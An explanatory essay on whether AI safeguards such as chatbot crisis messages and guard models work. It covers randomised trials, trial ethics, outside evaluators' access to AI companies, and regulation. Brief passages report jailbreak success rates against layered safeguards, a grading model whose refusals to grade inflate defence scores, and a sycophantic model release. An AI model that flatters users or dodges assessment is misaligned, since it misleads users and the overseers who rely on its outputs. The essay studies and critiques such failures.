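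In a continuous trial, a developer would release each new model with the safeguard to everyone except a small holdout, which would get the same model without it. Large developers have enough traffic to measure the safeguard's effect on faults in replies this way. A trial that counts hospital treatment for self-harm over six months is too slow to repeat for every version. A developer might therefore run such a trial occasionally and check the quality of replies at each release, assuming that the link between replies and self-harm has not changed.

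### A better safeguard or a safer system

Products rarely depend on one safeguard. Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that a better score for one safeguard is not evidence of a safer system. An invented example shows how the score can improve without making the system safer. A chatbot has a filter that screens requests and a guard model, a second model that checks for danger. Of 1,000 dangerous requests, the filter blocks 600 and the guard model misses 30. The developer then updates the filter, and it blocks 800.

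| | Blocked, of the 30 that the guard model misses | Blocked, of the other 970 | Requests that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 18 | 582 | 12 |
| New filter, equally better at both kinds | 24 | 776 | 6 |
| New filter, better only where the guard model already works | 18 | 782 | 12 |
| New filter, worse on the requests that the guard model misses | 8 | 792 | 22 |

All three new filters block 80% of dangerous requests, up from 60%, but the system's failures halve with one, stay the same with another, and nearly double with the third. These outcomes can't be told apart from the block rate alone.

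Measurements of real safeguards support part of the argument. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several against the same kind of attacker, who succeeded in 74% of attempts on the undefended model (95% confidence interval 69% to 79%). Six of the safeguards were not guard models, and with five of those the success rate stayed within that interval. The paper also distinguishes the share of prompts a safeguard blocks from its effect on successful attacks, because a prompt that gets through may not produce a harmful response. A developer could therefore raise the block rate of one of these safeguards without making the chatbot noticeably safer.

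The guard model, however, lowered the success rate from 74% to 3%, which is some evidence of a safer system. If a new layer can only block requests, and everything else stays the same, adding it cannot let more of the same dangerous requests through. There is more reason to doubt such evidence when a developer replaces a layer, as in the example, or retrains the model itself. *From Defender to Devil?* (2025) found neurons in language models that respond in opposite ways to different risks, and concluded that they play a key role in the unintended behaviour that can follow a defence. So a model that has become better at refusing one kind of request may have become worse in some other respect.

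Testing a component alone can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier studies reported high success rates for attacks on models without the filters that products usually include.

It is better to compare the whole system with the new safeguard to the whole system with the old one, using the same attacks and counting several kinds of harm. Even then, a safeguard built into the grading model can distort the result. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grading model refused to assess 240 of 8,003 replies. A second grader, from another developer, judged 167 of those to be successful attacks. Counting every refusal to grade as a safe reply would have made each defence look 7 to 9 percentage points better than it was.

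## Who could run such trials, and is it right to withhold a safeguard?

A randomised trial leaves some people without the safeguard. The argument against such trials is that, if the safeguard works, some of these people will come to harm that the developer could have prevented.

1. The developer has good reason to believe that the safeguard prevents serious harm.
2. It could give the safeguard to everyone at little cost.
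3. Anyone who can prevent serious harm at little cost ought to do so.
4. The developer therefore ought to give the safeguard to everyone, and a trial that withholds it is wrong.

Defenders of trials dispute the first two steps, because the third is hard to deny and the conclusion follows from all three. For a crisis message, the "good reason" is usually that graders prefer the new replies, which is weak evidence about self-harm. There was also good reason to expect a benefit from the online skills training for suicidal patients, yet the patients offered it harmed themselves more often than those in usual care. The downside of a crisis message may not be small either, if users learn to hide their distress from a chatbot that keeps bringing up hotlines.

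### Equipoise

Medical ethicists call the uncertainty that makes a trial fair "equipoise". On the strictest reading, doctors may enrol patients only if they have no preference between the treatments, which is rare. Benjamin Freedman proposed a more workable standard, "clinical equipoise", in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). It allows a trial if informed experts disagree about which treatment is better, even if the individual doctor prefers one. No patient then gets a treatment that the profession as a whole considers inferior.

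Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected in 2003 that equipoise holds researchers to the duty a doctor owes an individual patient, even though research has a different purpose. In their view, a trial is ethical if its risks are reasonable given what could be learned from it, and if participants consent and are not exploited. An AI developer is not its users' doctor, which favours Miller and Brody's standard, but it did build the product that may be putting those users at risk.

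A developer also has to consider what happens if it never runs a comparison. Suppose that every six months the chatbot flags 750,000 users, 1% of whom would seriously harm themselves without the proposed second step after the hotline number. The step either lowers or raises that risk by a fifth. The developer can release the step to everyone and never check its effect, release it to all but 60,000 people, or release it to only 60,000. With either of the last two options, the developer learns after six months whether the step helps or harms, and acts on the result. The table counts cases of self-harm over two years.

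| Choice | If the step works | If the step does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone without a comparison | 6,000 prevented | 6,000 caused |
| Release to all but 60,000 at first | 5,880 prevented | 1,380 caused |
| Give to only 60,000 at first | 4,620 prevented | 120 caused |

With these invented figures, the small trial is best if the developer thinks the step is less than 50% likely to work. Releasing the step with a holdout is best between 50% and 97%, and releasing it without any comparison is best only above 97%. The calculation assumes that the comparison's result is always correct and ignores the possibility that the step has no effect.

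These totals don't settle the ethical question. If the developer is 90% sure the step works, a holdout is best for users as a group, but each person in the holdout would be better off getting the step. If most experts share the developer's confidence, there is no longer equipoise, and the people in the holdout are taking a risk for others' benefit, which is hard to justify unless they have agreed to it.

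### A crisis message and a weapons block

The second step after a chatbot gives a hotline number is a good candidate for a trial. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether it would help, the comparison group still gets the hotline number, and the people at risk can consent in advance. Removing the hotline number itself would be harder to defend. Nobody has shown that giving the number in a chatbot prevents self-harm, but some users want it, and researchers can test the second step without removing it.

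A trial that withheld a block on help with biological weapons would meet almost none of the conditions for ethically withholding a safeguard. Few experts think that giving the public such help would make anyone safer. The likely victims are third parties, who can't consent. The trial also couldn't show whether the block prevents attacks, because attacks are far too rare to compare between groups.

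Developers can still test parts of such a block. The Active Site trial, for example, gave novices unfiltered models but only harmless laboratory tasks. A developer can also compare an old filter with a new one by running both on every request and blocking anything that either flags. This shows where the two filters disagree without leaving anyone less protected. Because a block can refuse legitimate biologists, a developer could also randomise verified researchers to two versions that both meet a minimum standard, and measure how much work each disrupts.

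### The parachute argument

Some interventions work so obviously that a trial would be absurd. In a satirical 2003 *BMJ* paper, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell reported that they had found no randomised trials of parachutes, and suggested that people who accept only randomised evidence should volunteer to take part in one.

Parachutes need no trial because their effect is so large. The review *Recreational Skydiving—Really That Dangerous?* found about one death per 90,000 jumps, over 62 million jumps. Without a parachute, almost everyone would die, and no difference between the people who jump with and without one could explain such a gap. Paul Glasziou, Iain Chalmers and colleagues suggested in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007) that confounding is unlikely to account for a tenfold difference in rates. The apparent halving of heart disease among hormone users and the 2.9-fold fall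 in bad replies after OpenAI's October 2025 update were both far smaller than that.

Robert Yeh and colleagues eventually ran the parachute trial and published it in 2018. They randomly assigned 23 people to jump from a parked aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average drop was 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. The researchers had also approached passengers on ordinary flights, but none of them took part.

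The joke's serious point is that a trial can find no benefit because the people who would benefit never enter it. A trial of a crisis message could have the same problem if it enrols only adults who consented while well and excludes anyone in immediate danger. A null result would then be weak evidence about how the message affects the users in most danger.

Doctors have also overused the parachute comparison. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues, in *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (2018), found 35 practices that medical authors had likened to parachutes. Researchers had tested or begun testing 22 of them in randomised trials, and only six of those had shown a clear benefit.

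The AI safeguard most like a parachute is probably a permission check that stops a chatbot from showing one patient's record to another. Without the check, the breach would happen at once. The check prevents it unless the check itself fails, so a developer needs to know only how often that happens. A weapons block is just as simple, but the risk without it is very different. Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies, whereas almost nobody with an unrestricted chatbot makes a weapon. The block is worth using without a trial because a single failure could be catastrophic, not because its effect is obvious. Neither reason applies to a crisis message.

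### How medicine protects participants

Medical researchers use several protections, because a trial that starts in equipoise may not stay there.

- Participants give informed consent, which means that they know about the random assignment and the main risks, and can leave without losing their usual care.
- An ethics committee that is independent of the researchers reviews the plan before anyone enrols. American rules let such committees waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable.
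- An independent monitoring board sees the results for each group while the trial is running, when the researchers themselves usually do not, and applies stopping rules written in advance.

A developer running its own trial especially needs a board like the one that stopped the Women's Health Initiative's hormone trial, because the developer's staff may have built the safeguard, announced it and promised it to regulators.

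Consent is harder to obtain for a chatbot trial than for a drug trial. Someone who has just typed that they want to die is in no state to consider a consent form, so the developer has to ask beforehand. But if it asks millions of people while they are well, those who agree to join a suicide study will differ from users in general. Teenagers would also need a parent's permission, and those who most want to hide their distress from their parents may be the least likely to ask for it.

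### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute over experiments on online users concerns a study that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Facebook filtered the news feeds of 689,003 people, showing some fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words.

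The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to change users' moods without asking. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. According to press reports, that policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics committee did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern, noting that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but that the study might not have fully met the principles of those rules on consent and opting out.

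Defenders replied that Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw, and constantly changed its methods. The legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the tendency to object to comparing two policies, but not to imposing either one, the "A/B illusion". In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), she and her colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. For example, people often thought it was fine for a hospital to introduce either of two safety reminders for all its doctors, but wrong to assign the reminders at random to see which saved more patients.

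### Is every release an experiment?

Meyer's argument applies to safeguards. A developer that releases an untested crisis message to everyone exposes more people to unknown effects than a trial would. It doesn't ask for their consent, no board watches for harm, and without a comparison group the developer may never find out what the message did. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached all of ChatGPT's users in this way.

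Critics can answer that intentions matter. In an ordinary release, the company gives everyone the version it believes is best for them, whereas in a trial it deliberately gives some people a version it may think is worse, to learn something. The argument also seems too broad, because if any decision with uncertain effects counts as an experiment, a drug company could claim that its trials need no more consent than a change to its packaging.

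The critics are right that an ordinary release doesn't excuse a trial from getting consent. But Meyer's argument shows that releasing an untested safeguard to everyone isn't necessarily the cautious choice. The argument is most convincing when the developer could reasonably have given either version to everyone, such as a hotline number with or without a second step. Facebook's study meets that condition much less clearly, because hiding friends' good news was not a serious proposal for improving the product.

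The consent required should depend on what the trial does. If a trial compares two reasonable wordings by grading the replies, a general notice and a way to opt out may be enough. A trial that tracks participants through their hospital records requires their explicit agreement, whichever version they get.

### Money, people and time

An ethical trial also has to be practical. The Active Site trial, which found no clear benefit from AI, cost $1.9 million. That is comparable to the cost of building a major biology benchmark, estimated at $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another. One of the trial's authors thinks people are scarcer than money, especially people who can run a complicated operation. The trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work, including designing the laboratory tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants.

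Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. AI companies typically release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, so a trial like this can't inform the decision to release it.

The same author therefore proposes running in-depth trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Several models could share a trial, because most of the cost is fixed once the participants are in place. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials.

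The proposal depends on releases being reversible. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company can tighten its safeguards if the model runs on the company's own servers, but not if anyone can download the weights. The author also excludes cases where the risk between trials would be intolerable or the wait too long. Developers would need stronger safeguards ready before the results arrive, because a good classifier can take months to build.

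At two trials a year, validating the benchmark for crisis conversations in the earlier example would still take about ten years, because it needed about 20 field trials. Testing several safeguards in each trial would shorten that. Trials inside a product should be cheaper than laboratory trials, since large developers already have the software to assign users at random. Most of the extra cost would come from obtaining consent and tracking participants' health.

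### Who has the data, and who wants the answer?

Only the developer can randomise its users and access the full record of their conversations. Outsiders can use public collections of chats, but forecasts from these were off by a factor of about three. Hospitals and public agencies hold the records of injuries and deaths, so no single organisation has everything a trial measuring self-harm needs.

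The developer also has mixed incentives to run a trial. A positive result would be good publicity, but a negative one could become evidence in a lawsuit, and a company that never runs the trial has no result to disclose. The anger over the study Facebook chose to publish gave companies another reason to keep experiments private. Bereaved families, regulators and independent researchers want the answer more than the developer does, but they lack the data.

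One solution would be to divide the work. The developer assigns the groups and sends a coded list to an independent research centre. Hospitals send the centre their records for the users who consented. The centre registers its analysis in advance, compares the groups, and publishes the result whatever it is. The developer never sees the medical records and can't withhold the finding.

### What outside evaluators can see

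Nothing like that exists yet, but outsiders have recently gained more access to AI companies. Until 2026 they often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It had more control over an earlier review by METR staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part, although it did neither.

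OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes other terms.

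| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

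Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

Critics told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

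Redactions matter even where access is broad. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, answered that the material could help other developers move faster. White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can base safety standards on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

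Trade secrets would be a weaker excuse for redacting a safeguard trial. A company could publish in full how many people were in each group and how many harmed themselves while revealing very little about how to build a model.

None of the announced projects is such a trial. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. Transluce's project is the most relevant to the problem with offline evidence, because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture includes testing safeguards, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but the announcement mentions no comparison of outcomes among users.

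### What companies promise and laws require

Developers' own safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, don't fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members check whether safeguards work by measuring classifiers' errors, hiring red teams, paying outsiders to find weaknesses and monitoring safeguards after release. The list includes no randomised comparison, and the Forum names validation "against realistic threats" as work still to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for all criteria was 18%, and the best was 34%. They argue that companies should keep verifying their safeguards over time, because these may not perform as expected in deployment.

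The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, it also requires testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It does not require a comparison with what would have happened without a safeguard. The Act permits but does not require companies to test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. A company that does this normally needs official approval and the participants' informed consent, and must be able to reverse the system's decisions. These protections resemble those in medicine.

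California's SB 53 comes a little closer. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, in part, how they use outsiders to assess the effectiveness of their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But the law doesn't specify what counts as evidence of effectiveness, so a red-team exercise could be enough.

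New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require companies to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but a company that promised only offline tests can keep them without producing any evidence about people.

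These state laws mainly concern catastrophes, for which trials in deployment are least useful. Self-harm is common enough to study, and another California law, SB 243, deals with it. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those counts will not show whether the referrals helped anyone.

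Mukundan and colleagues propose a stricter rule for AI systems that draw conclusions about people, which would include a classifier that labels a user suicidal. An institution would have to file a "validity case" stating its exact claim, the evidence for it and the setting in which the claim holds. If the evidence failed, it would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim. A regulator could apply the same rule to a crisis message without demanding a trial before every release. A company that had only graded replies could say that its replies had improved, but would need evidence about users to say that the message prevents suicide.
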